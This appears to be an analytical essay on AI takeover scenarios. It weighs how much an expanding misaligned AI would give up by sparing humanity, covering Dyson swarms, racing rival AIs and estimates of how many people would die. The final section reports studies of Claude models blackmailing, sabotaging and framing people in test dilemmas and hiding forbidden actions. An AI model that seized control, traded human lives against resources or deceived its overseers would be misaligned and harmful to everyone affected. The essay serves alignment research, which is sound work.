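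If an AI like that devotes very few resources to human survival, it might keep people alive without preserving the Earth as a living planet. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. He counts scanning as survival only if the people scanned would accept it.

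Ord, writing about human expansion, thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made our spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improved our chance of launching them at all by the same amount. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could make the same calculation. It would wait a year to test its probes if the tests made failure even slightly less likely. It might do less damage to Earth during that year, but only by coincidence, and it would have no reason to turn down its power plants while it waited.

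### AIs that cannot afford to wait

All these estimates assume that the AI cares about the final size of its territory and not about when it gets it. An impatient AI would lose far more from a month's delay. If it values a gain 1 percent less for each year of waiting, a month's delay reduces the value of its whole future by about 0.08 percent, which is 50 million times the share of galaxies lost in Ord's estimate. Greenblatt suggests that an AI caring slightly about people would not protect them if a month's delay lost it much more than a millionth of what it values. The loss reaches a millionth at a discount rate of just over 0.001 percent a year.

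An impatient AI would also value Earth more relative to distant resources. If it discounts the future at 1 percent a year, resources it receives in a thousand years are worth only about 0.004 percent as much as the same resources today, and reaching other galaxies would take millions of years.

Greenblatt mentions two things that make this less alarming. Impatient AIs have less reason to attempt a takeover, because much of what they would gain may have lost its value to them by the time they win. They are also more likely to accept a deal with humans that benefits them straight away. However, neither point would help people once an impatient AI had taken over.

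A patient AI can be in just as much of a hurry if it has rivals. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI that moves a few days sooner than the others can end up with a much larger share, even though they would gain almost nothing if they all moved a few days sooner, because the reachable universe hardly shrinks in that time.

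The size of this effect depends on how fast the AIs grow. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries and later divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries. Only one pauses for a while to protect Earth. The table shows the final share of the AI that pauses, which would have been 50 percent without the pause.

| Doubling time | After a 2-day pause | After a 1-month pause | After a 1-year pause |
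|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 month | 48.9% | 33.3% | 0.02% |
| 1 week | 45.1% | 4.7% | practically nothing |

At Binder's growth rates, two days would make very little difference. They would matter much more if the industries doubled every week, or if the larger AI could defeat the smaller one and take everything. Yet even the mildest case in the table is too large a loss for an AI that cares only slightly about people. In a drop from 50 to 49.9 percent, it would lose about a five-hundredth of its resources, roughly two million times the billionth it might have been willing to give up for them.

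Binder has a similar example with two countries. Both could grow by 80 percent a year, but one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half and consumes the rest. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and at the same rates the gap would be more than fiftyfold after ten years. Worry about falling behind is enough to push each country to grow faster, even if neither is hostile to people or indifferent to the climate. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, lists among its topics how competition makes restraint on growth unstable.

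The rival AIs could solve this by waiting together. If both pause for a month, each still gets half, and they lose only the 17 trillionths that a single AI would have lost. Each must be able to check that the other has stopped building. Waste heat would help, because a secret industry large enough to matter would glow in the infrared. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as a danger only if the AIs fail to coordinate and if sparing people would mean any one of them losing a substantial part of its resources.

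He also points out that the expansion goes ahead even if only some AIs want rapid growth, as long as the others neither fight them nor reach an agreement with them. For example, if one AI kept doubling its power plants every year, Earth would heat up even if a dozen others had no wish to grow.

Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources. In his reply to Christiano, he suspects they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which he thinks would end such conflicts quickly. If he is right, the race could end before the heat became dangerous.

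## Mercury taken apart to build solar collectors

An AI that needed more energy than Earth could supply would probably turn to the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization could take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a group of orbiting solar collectors that would capture nearly all of the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily aliens could have reached us from other galaxies, so they designed a way for humans to send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy. The design uses only known physics and assumes that machines can do any job people can do, so a superintelligence could carry it out at least as well as humans could.

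### The design

Mercury is so close to the Sun that a square metre of collector there receives about 9,000 watts, more than six times as much as at Earth's distance. The planet is about 70 percent metal. Its gravity is weak enough that lifting a kilogram clear of it takes about 9 million joules, a seventh of what it takes on Earth.

Armstrong and Sandberg would turn half of Mercury into reflectors that concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, that half comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Besides treating half of the planet's material as usable, they assume that:

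- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface
- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to the mines as usable energy
- a tenth of that energy lifts material into space, while refining and losses take the rest
- making collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

The first panels would deliver about 3 billion watts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Each new collector then powers more mining. One square metre delivers 3,000 watts, of which 300 lift rock. Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, so over the whole job a kilogram takes only about 5.5 million joules to lift. In a year, one square metre of collector can therefore lift about 1,700 kilograms, enough for some 220 square metres of new collector. But these come into use only after five years. If A(t) is the area in place after t years, then

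growth of A per year = 220 × A(t − 5)

Once the swarm is well under way, this rule makes it grow about 2.9-fold each year. The exact efficiencies matter little, because halving the 220 would only reduce the growth to 2.6-fold. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

The blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the mines would melt. If the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000 K. If the machinery gives off as much energy in heat as it puts into lifting, disassembling Mercury would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 K and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K.

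The objection is sound, but an AI could avoid most of the problem by using less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the reflectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Covering the whole sphere with iron film that thin would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the asteroid belt's. The struts and engines would add to this, but the AI might still leave most of Mercury in place. Earth would still lose its sunlight, because the shade depends on the collectors' area, not their mass.

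### When Earth would go dark

The LessWrong question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks what would happen to us if a moderately nice AI left Earth alone but used the rest of the Solar System to build a Dyson swarm. The reflectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design have the same total area as the sphere, so they would cover the Sun completely if arranged perfectly. Reflectors scattered at random would overlap and block only 63 percent of the light.

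The five-year wait also means that Earth would darken after Mercury disappeared. The table applies the growth rule above to Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, assuming no overlap. The dates could easily be wrong by a year or two.

| Year | Share of Mercury's material launched | Share of Earth's sunlight blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 29 | 12% | 0.06% |
| 31 | 85% | 0.4% |
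| 32 | 100% | 1% |
| 33 | 100% | 4% |
| 34 | 100% | 12% |
| 35 | 100% | 33% |
| 36 | 100% | 85% |

Daylight on Earth would stay almost unchanged for three decades, then nearly all of it would disappear in about three years. By the time people noticed the Sun dimming, the AI would already have launched the material for the whole swarm. If heat limited the mining, as thequantummilkman expects, the light would fade over decades or longer.

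### A gap for Earth

Whether an AI would want to leave Earth its daylight depends on its motives, but geometry determines how much sunlight it would have to give up. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap in the collectors sized to Earth's share of sunlight would be about 4,900 kilometres across. People on Earth would see only a speck of the Sun's surface through it, and Earth would get about a thirty-thousandth of its normal daylight. The gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to show the full disc.

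The gap would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. An AI that didn't want to keep moving it could leave a permanent opening along Earth's whole yearly path. For an Earth of radius r at a distance d from the Sun, the opening would be a band 2r/d radians wide. Its share of the sphere is

(2π × 2r/d) / 4π = r/d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

This is almost 100,000 times Earth's share of sunlight, even with the Sun treated as a point. A permanent band that showed the Sun's full disc would take up 0.74 percent of the sphere. The table applies these shares to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, the fortune in Yudkowsky's analogy.

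| What the AI does | Share of the Sun's output it gives up | Share of Arnault's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Loses only the light that lands on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Leaves no gap and lights Earth with lamps | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | $230 |
| Moves a gap that shows the full disc | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Leaves a permanent band, with the Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Leaves a permanent band that shows the full disc | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

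The $77 is the best measure of what the AI would lose by sparing Earth, because the light that lands on Earth is the only light it couldn't collect somewhere else. Outer collectors could catch the rest, but they would have to be large. Around Earth's orbit, the light from a moving gap would spread over a disc about 4.4 million kilometres across, so catching it would take about 0.04 percent more collector area than the swarm already has.

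The AI could instead light Earth with lamps. If the swarm turned a third of the sunlight it caught into artificial daylight, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take only 1.4 billionths of the Sun's output. The AI could then enclose the Sun completely, without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

A moving gap would also have to be maintained. A collector at Mercury's distance, orbiting in the same plane as Earth, would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days and would have to stay edge-on for about six and a half hours each time. If the collectors stopped turning, the gap would close within hours, so Earth would depend on the AI continuing to want it open.

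But the AI would have to steer its collectors even if it didn't care about Earth. Collectors need to cross one another's paths to catch light in every direction, and Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how soon they would crash if nobody guided them:

time to first collision ≈ orbital period / (2π × share of the sky covered)

For a full swarm at Mercury's distance, this comes to about two weeks. At Earth's distance it is about two months, but once crashes began, the fragments could destroy the whole swarm in little more than two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise finds that an untended swarm with random orbits would immediately destroy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg don't see steering as a major difficulty, since suitable orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for corrections. If they are right, the AI could keep a gap open for Earth by adding one more rule to a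 steering system it needs anyway. The extra upkeep would probably be small compared with the light let through to Earth.

If the swarm shatters after all, the resulting dust could still darken Earth until it disperses, because fine dust blocks more light than the same mass of solid collectors.

### Whether Earth would freeze

Without a gap or lamps, Earth would lose its daylight, but it would not necessarily freeze. Computers and factories turn the energy they use into heat, which the swarm must get rid of. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that when a swarm uses its energy this way, the temperature of its outer side depends only on the star's output and the swarm's radius. At Mercury's distance, each square metre has to radiate about 9,000 watts. The outer side must therefore have a temperature T (in kelvin) at which

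5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ = 9,000

which gives about 630 K, or 360 °C. Something that hot glows almost entirely in infrared. The glow spreads out just as sunlight does, so Earth would receive about as many watts as before.

Earth's climate would still change. Sunlight now passes through the air and warms the ground, while much of the swarm's infrared would warm the air first, which would weaken the greenhouse effect. But snow, which reflects most visible light, absorbs nearly all infrared at these wavelengths. If Earth absorbed all the infrared and had no greenhouse effect, its average temperature would be about 5 °C, compared with 15 °C now. Ice would probably spread a long way, but the oceans wouldn't freeze solid.

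The loss of visible light would be deadlier. A typical photon from the swarm would carry only about a seventh of the energy of a photon of the red light that chlorophyll absorbs, so photosynthesis would stop. Crops would die within weeks, and ocean food chains that depend on plankton would collapse soon afterwards. Most people would starve while the planet was still fairly warm.

Earth would freeze if the AI stored the energy or sent it away instead of using it nearby. Dai (1997), in *PHYS*, a message to a futurist mailing list, considers a civilization that saves sunlight by turning it into something like antimatter. The swarm would then radiate only the part that its heat engines couldn't convert. If a fraction f of the Sun's output still reaches space as heat, the formula for waste heat on Earth, run in reverse, gives an average temperature of

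T = 288 K × f^(1/4)

Earth's average temperature falls to 0 °C when f is about 0.81, so Earth would begin to freeze if the AI stored or exported about a fifth of the Sun's energy. Growing ice sheets would reflect more of any remaining sunlight and hasten the freeze. Exporting a third would lower the average to −13 °C. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm might export energy at nearly that rate while launching probes, but the launches would last only six hours and hardly cool the planet. The laws of thermodynamics would allow a perfect swarm at Mercury's distance to store about 95 percent of the Sun's energy, and Earth's average would then fall towards −135 °C.

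In that extreme case, most land would freeze within weeks. The upper hundred metres of the sea hold enough heat to delay freezing for about a year, after which ice would cover the oceans. The ice would insulate the deep water, which could stay liquid for tens of thousands of years. Some microbes living on chemicals from the sea floor might survive there. People would need sealed shelters with their own power.

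### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

An AI could avoid blocking Earth's sunlight by putting its collectors farther from the Sun than Earth is, but then Earth would overheat. It would receive heat from collectors on every side in addition to its usual sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines this problem for a swarm of solar cells, which work badly when hot. A complete sphere beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

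Peters's compromise was a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 percent of the sky, turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. The waste-heat formula gives about 8 K of warming for panels that emit heat equally from both sides, so they would have to send most of their heat outwards. Peters told pv magazine that he approached the subject partly with humour, and that the sphere stands for unintended consequences such as climate change.

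This would be a wasteful way to spare Earth. The partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass, and has nearly seven times the area of a complete sphere at Mercury's distance. An AI that built it and stopped there would also leave 96 percent of the Sun's output unused. By building close to the Sun and maintaining a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, it could capture almost all of the Sun's output without taking Earth's daylight.

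Peters rejects spheres inside Earth's orbit because they would either be too hot for solar cells or block too much of Earth's sunlight. But a gap in the sphere would let sunlight through to Earth, and heat engines can run at temperatures that would ruin solar cells. An indifferent AI would have little reason to choose the outer orbit, where each square metre of collector receives only a thirtieth as much sunlight as at Mercury's distance.

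### Taking the Sun apart

Even a full swarm collects only the Sun's light. An AI might also want the Sun's matter, which is mostly hydrogen and could fuel reactors for far longer than the Sun will shine. Some people on LessWrong expect AIs to take the Sun apart within 10,000 years.

Star lifting, an idea that David Criswell popularized in 1985, means removing matter from a star. Done slowly, it could help Earth, because a lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) mentions a cautious scenario in which lasers strengthen the wind of gas leaving a Sun-like star, so that it loses about 3 percent of its mass over 600 million years. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year. In this simulation, Earth stays at a comfortable distance from the Sun for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

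Taking the whole Sun apart quickly is much harder. Overcoming its gravity would take as much energy as it now puts out in 20 to 30 million years. Lifting one kilogram off the Sun takes about 190 billion joules, roughly ten times Harry's figure. Fusion could supply that energy, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to lift about 3,000 kilograms. But the heat would be a problem for Earth. To finish in 10,000 years, the AI would need two to three thousand times the Sun's present output. If 1 percent of that leaked out evenly as heat, Earth would receive 20 to 30 times as much heat as it does now, and its surface would become hot enough to melt lead. To spare Earth, an AI working that fast would have to shield it from the heat as well as replace its sunlight.

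Earth's orbit could also change. Earth would keep circling much as before as long as the Sun's matter stayed inside the orbit and fairly evenly spread. If the AI gradually shipped half of that matter out of the Solar System, the orbit would become twice as wide.

Replacing the sunlight would be easy by comparison. Harry describes an artificial sun that delivers 173,000 trillion watts, as much power as Earth now receives from sunlight. Fusion reactors floating in a giant planet's atmosphere would supply the energy, and an array of lasers 15 kilometres across would beam it to Earth. At the energy yield Harry gives, the reactors would burn about 1.3 tonnes of fuel a second. The giant planets have enough fuel for nine million billion years. Lighting Earth for five billion years would use fuel equal to about a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass.

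Yudkowsky's figure of 800 billion watts for human bodies is less than 1/200,000 of Harry's figure. If crops turned 1 percent of the light they received into food, feeding those bodies would take 80 trillion watts of light, about four times humanity's present energy use.

| What the AI keeps going | Power needed | Share of the Sun's present output |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies alone | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
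| Humanity's present energy supply | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Light for crops | 8 × 10¹³ W | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Nearly all of the power in the last two rows goes to keeping wild plants alive and the climate livable. An AI that wanted to save people but didn't care about forests or oceans could grow their food under lamps in shelters, using about a two-thousandth of the light needed to replace sunlight for the whole Earth.

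## An AI that values human survival very slightly

Keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources, but an indifferent AI would not devote even that much to it. An AI that cared slightly about human survival, enough to devote a billionth to a trillionth of its resources to it, might do so. In that case, whether people survive could depend on how large space is.

### Christiano's argument

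In his 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano compares what an AI would gain by killing people, a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, with what humans are willing to spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is $100,000. He writes that most societies would pay much more than $100 a year to preserve the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects keeping Earth livable to delay the AI by a month, which is like humanity spending $1,700 a year.

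An AI could come to care about people in many ways, because training forms preferences messily. People created it, it has dealt with them, and they once looked like important actors in its world. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care at all. He could accept a 50 percent chance that it would care slightly, but he considers 10 percent too low.

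In a longer exchange with Soares the same year, he defined the trait as respect for the preferences of weak agents that already exist. People care a little about what actual cows want, not just about having cows around. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting such agents. Humans are the only example we have of a mind this intelligent, so anyone who expects AIs to spend less than a trillionth is predicting a million times less kindness than humans show. Humans also became kind without anyone trying to make them so, whereas AI companies train their systems to imitate kind people and reward them for seeming kind.

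One example is weak evidence, as Christiano knows, but his argument needs an AI to have only a small amount of kindness. He adds that the more jumbled an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects at least one of an AI's many wants to have no limit. Both could be right about the same AI, which would then want endless energy and also want people to live, and would act according to how it traded one off against the other.

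A slight preference for doing something else with Earth could also decide whether humans survive. Christiano mentions AIs that want to turn this particular planet into a giant data centre, and AIs that just don't like humans very much.

### An improved copy of humanity

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of making an AI want what its developers intend. He accepts that a small amount of the right kind of caring might be enough for it to spare us. The hard part, in his view, is getting it to care about the right thing. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI will care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but it might then build an optimized copy of humanity, which he counts as killing us.

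He compares this with human conservation. People trying to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. In the answer about slight caring at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a technologically mature humanity would remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, or at least give the hosts an anaesthetic. An AI's wish to preserve people would mix with its other wishes in the same way. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understand friendship.

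Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish an AI that holds all human values weakly from one that holds only some of them strongly. An AI that gave a billionth of its weight to everything people value might provide a small but good future. An AI that held nearly all human values at full strength, but did not value novelty, might repeat the same "best" day forever. They think training is more likely to produce an AI with some pieces of human values than one that holds all of them weakly.

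Even "free people getting what they want" has many possible interpretations. An AI could grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It could hold people permanently to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes listening, so you try another plan if the creatures you want to help say that yours is as bad as murder. Soares was more worried that people would agree to each change and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive long reflection. He thought an AI might eventually see no reason to favour people who happen to be alive over others it could create and would like better.

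Christiano has the stronger position on survival alone. An AI can leave people alive without a complete theory of what is good for them, as long as it gives some weight to their objection to dying. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during the exchange, becoming more open to the idea that an AI might warp existing people instead of killing them. Soares is more convincing when he doubts that those people would have a good life, especially if the AI kept adjusting them.

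One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* asked why developers can't solve alignment by strengthening an AI's slight concern for people, if that concern comes so easily. An AI that spends a billionth of its resources on people spends the rest on other goals. Developers would have to displace nearly all of those goals to make it work mainly for people, which is much harder than making it care about people slightly.

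### A billionth of the universe is twenty galaxies

Another reader of Greenblatt's post objected that even a tiny share of the reachable universe is a lot. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, a billionth is 20 galaxies, and a trillionth is about two billion stars. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight liking for humanity would by default give humanity nothing, because it could use every galaxy for something it likes better.

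The way an AI cares about human survival matters a lot, as two imaginary AIs show. The *reserving AI* sets aside a billionth of whatever it owns for human survival. The *comparing AI* instead weighs a living Earth against whatever else the same resources could provide.

A comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site describes an AI that counts killing one person as −1 and each star it can use for its own purposes as +1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter thought such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but would give them only what they needed to live.

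It would hardly slow down. By Ord's figures, the AI loses about three galaxies for each year it waits. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is about 9,500 stars a second, so the comparing AI would wait 14 minutes for people. If it waited a month, it would lose 25 billion stars, and it would do that only if it valued each person at more than three stars.

The table shows what happens to both AIs in universes of different sizes, assuming that a month's delay always loses the same share of the galaxies.

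| Galaxies within reach | Stars lost in a month's delay | Most the reserving AI would give up | Most the comparing AI would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 100 | 8 million |
| 1 million | about 1.3 million | 100 million | 8 million |
| 20 billion | 25 billion | 2 trillion | 8 million |

The reserving AI would wait a month in all three universes. With the comparing AI, a bigger universe is worse for people, because that AI would wait only if the universe had no more than about 6.4 million galaxies. It would wait in the two smaller universes but not in the largest, which is the one we live in.

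Let N be the number of stars within reach, p the share of them that the AI loses by sparing Earth, s the share that the reserving AI sets aside, and h the number of stars that the comparing AI thinks humanity is worth. The conditions for sparing Earth are

reserving AI: s > p

comparing AI: h > p × N, or h/N > p

The indifferent AI would give up nothing for humanity, while the comparing AI would give up a share of at most h/N, which shrinks as the universe grows. With the numbers above, that share is about four parts in 10¹⁵, or 1/250 of a trillionth. So the comparing AI would sacrifice up to eight million stars for humanity and still fall far short of caring slightly about it.

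The two conditions become the same kind of test if the AI gets less value from each extra star than from the one before. If the value it gets is the logarithm of its resources, losing a share p of them lowers that value by about p, however many stars it starts with. The reader with the peaches thought that defenders of slight caring were assuming something like this without saying so.

### Greenblatt's answer

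Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He says an AI cares slightly if it would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on keeping people alive, even after learning how much else those resources could buy. He distinguishes this from a slight preference. He agrees that an AI concerned only with how the universe's matter ends up would have no reason to keep the people who happened to be using some of it first.

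He thinks it is natural for minds to care about more than the final arrangement of matter, because humans do. Even fairly utilitarian people, he writes, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. They also wouldn't kill aliens for their planet if leaving them alone meant giving up so little.

People are bad at feeling the difference between a thousand and a billion. A critic in the discussion called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect the same weakness in a superintelligence, because they thought it would badly damage a more advanced mind's abilities. Another reader calculated that if the matter needed to support one person were turned into a computer, it could do more in one second than all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

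In that comparison, the reader allowed only eight tonnes of matter per person, which for everyone alive comes to less than a ten-millionth of the asteroid belt. The comparison would sway an AI that cares only about total computation, but not one that refuses to kill people for computing power, and an AI can refuse without being confused about large numbers.

Greenblatt's definition makes his argument consistent, but it can't show that AIs will care in this way. An AI that judges its own actions might, much as the trading AI considered only legal trades. But one that judges only outcomes probably wouldn't, unless its returns diminished steeply.

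An AI that cares slightly about human survival might still fail to protect people. It might have billions of other wants that matter to it just as much, and if it divided its resources evenly among ten billion wants, each would get one ten-billionth. It might also never act on such a minor wish. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations almost never pursue tiny priorities well when these are unrelated to their main work, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this. One reader suggested that the AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as it does about people, in which case protecting them all would be a much larger job.

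### Earth, shelters or uploads

What an AI that cares slightly about humans would preserve depends partly on how much it would have to give up. According to Greenblatt, it would give up the most by saving the planet, less by keeping people physically alive, and the least by keeping them as uploads (scanned brains running as software). Nearly all of the loss comes from delaying its expansion at the start. He describes an AI that expands at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then resumes expanding.

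| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's guess | Delay or share lost, at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a living planet | probably less than a year's delay, almost certainly less than three | a year is 200 trillionths |
| People in shelters | probably less than a month, very likely less than a year | a month is 17 trillionths |
| People as uploads only | about a trillionth of resources, perhaps less | a trillionth is two days |

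Once people were safe, an AI would give up almost nothing more by leaving them a whole star. About 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach, so losing one would matter as much to a patient AI as delaying its expansion into space by a ten-thousandth of a second.

Greenblatt also expects that sheltering people would delay an AI about as long as uploading them, because it has to round them up first in either case. If he is right, an AI willing to save people as software would usually have to care only a little more to save their bodies too. One reader still found uploads more likely, since the AI could store people now and decide later what to do with them. Greenblatt agrees that uploads that are never run are dead, but he thinks running some of them would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to do it would.

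Many people would consider a scan that destroyed their body to be death, even if a computer then ran a copy of their mind. Greenblatt says that counting every scan without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates.

### How many people would die

In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He also counts someone as dead if the AI changes them against their will into a very different person, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. He calls his numbers low-effort and very speculative.

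The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion. He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive is not enough. That gives

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70 percent. He raises this slightly because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

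| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no separate figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover figures assume that expansion has not already killed everyone. If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction comes to 22 percent, close to his 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die:

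0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

His figure for the takeover relies partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and may fear sanctions if they commit mass murder, while an AI has less need for subjects or trade. This is a good objection, though an AI could also have a reason to avoid killing people while it still needed human allies.

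Greenblatt later became a little more pessimistic. He put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent. If the 25 percent also covers expansion alone, it replaces his earlier 15 percent and raises the chance of extinction from all three causes to about 32 percent. If it covers every cause, it equals his earlier total.

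He also gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Most of his 85 percent therefore depends on outside parties offering AIs something in return for sparing people. Without such offers, the first step of his calculation would be 0.35 × 0.80, or 28 percent, and expansion would probably kill most people. Readers who doubt that anyone will make such offers have reason to be much more pessimistic than his headline figures suggest.

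Levin, another LessWrong writer, expects AI either to kill very few people or to kill nearly everyone. Levin's estimates cover superintelligence in general, including cases where it never takes over: a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance of something in between, and a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die. That figure fits if all the takeovers are in the last two groups and about half of humanity dies in the middle one:

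(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

Levin thinks people facing boiling oceans would fight back, so an AI would need just enough concern to spare its opponents but too little to avoid killing billions by accident. Hospitals, power grids and armies also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

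The argument about resistance is strongest while people still have working armies. Once an AI controls the weapons and factories, it could shelter some people and ignore the rest with little resistance, which makes Greenblatt's intermediate outcomes easier to imagine. Levin also doubts that a rebellious AI will calculate so carefully. When present systems defy people, Levin writes, they often seem to have taken on a confused or malicious character. An AI in that state might destroy humanity even if it would lose a lot by doing so and little by sparing us.

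### Evidence from present models

Researchers can test whether the values they train into current models generalize, meaning that they carry over to new situations, but nobody can test whether a superintelligence would spend a billionth of its resources on people. An AI's slight concern for people would have to carry over from conversations with them to the control of whole galaxies.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report some of the most encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of Anthropic's AI model Claude. They gave it fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate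 fell to about 3 percent.

Training on quite different cases worked even better. In these, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the AI had nothing to gain from behaving badly. This training matched the best results from the similar cases with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

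This is evidence for Christiano's side, because it shows that training can teach a model a value that it applies in unfamiliar circumstances. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

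Anthropic's researchers are less optimistic in more recent work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As that ability grows, researchers learn less about a model's motives from what it writes.

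Bad behaviour can generalize too. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explained in a podcast interview summarized by Qureshi (2026) that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this. OpenAI has since studied whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

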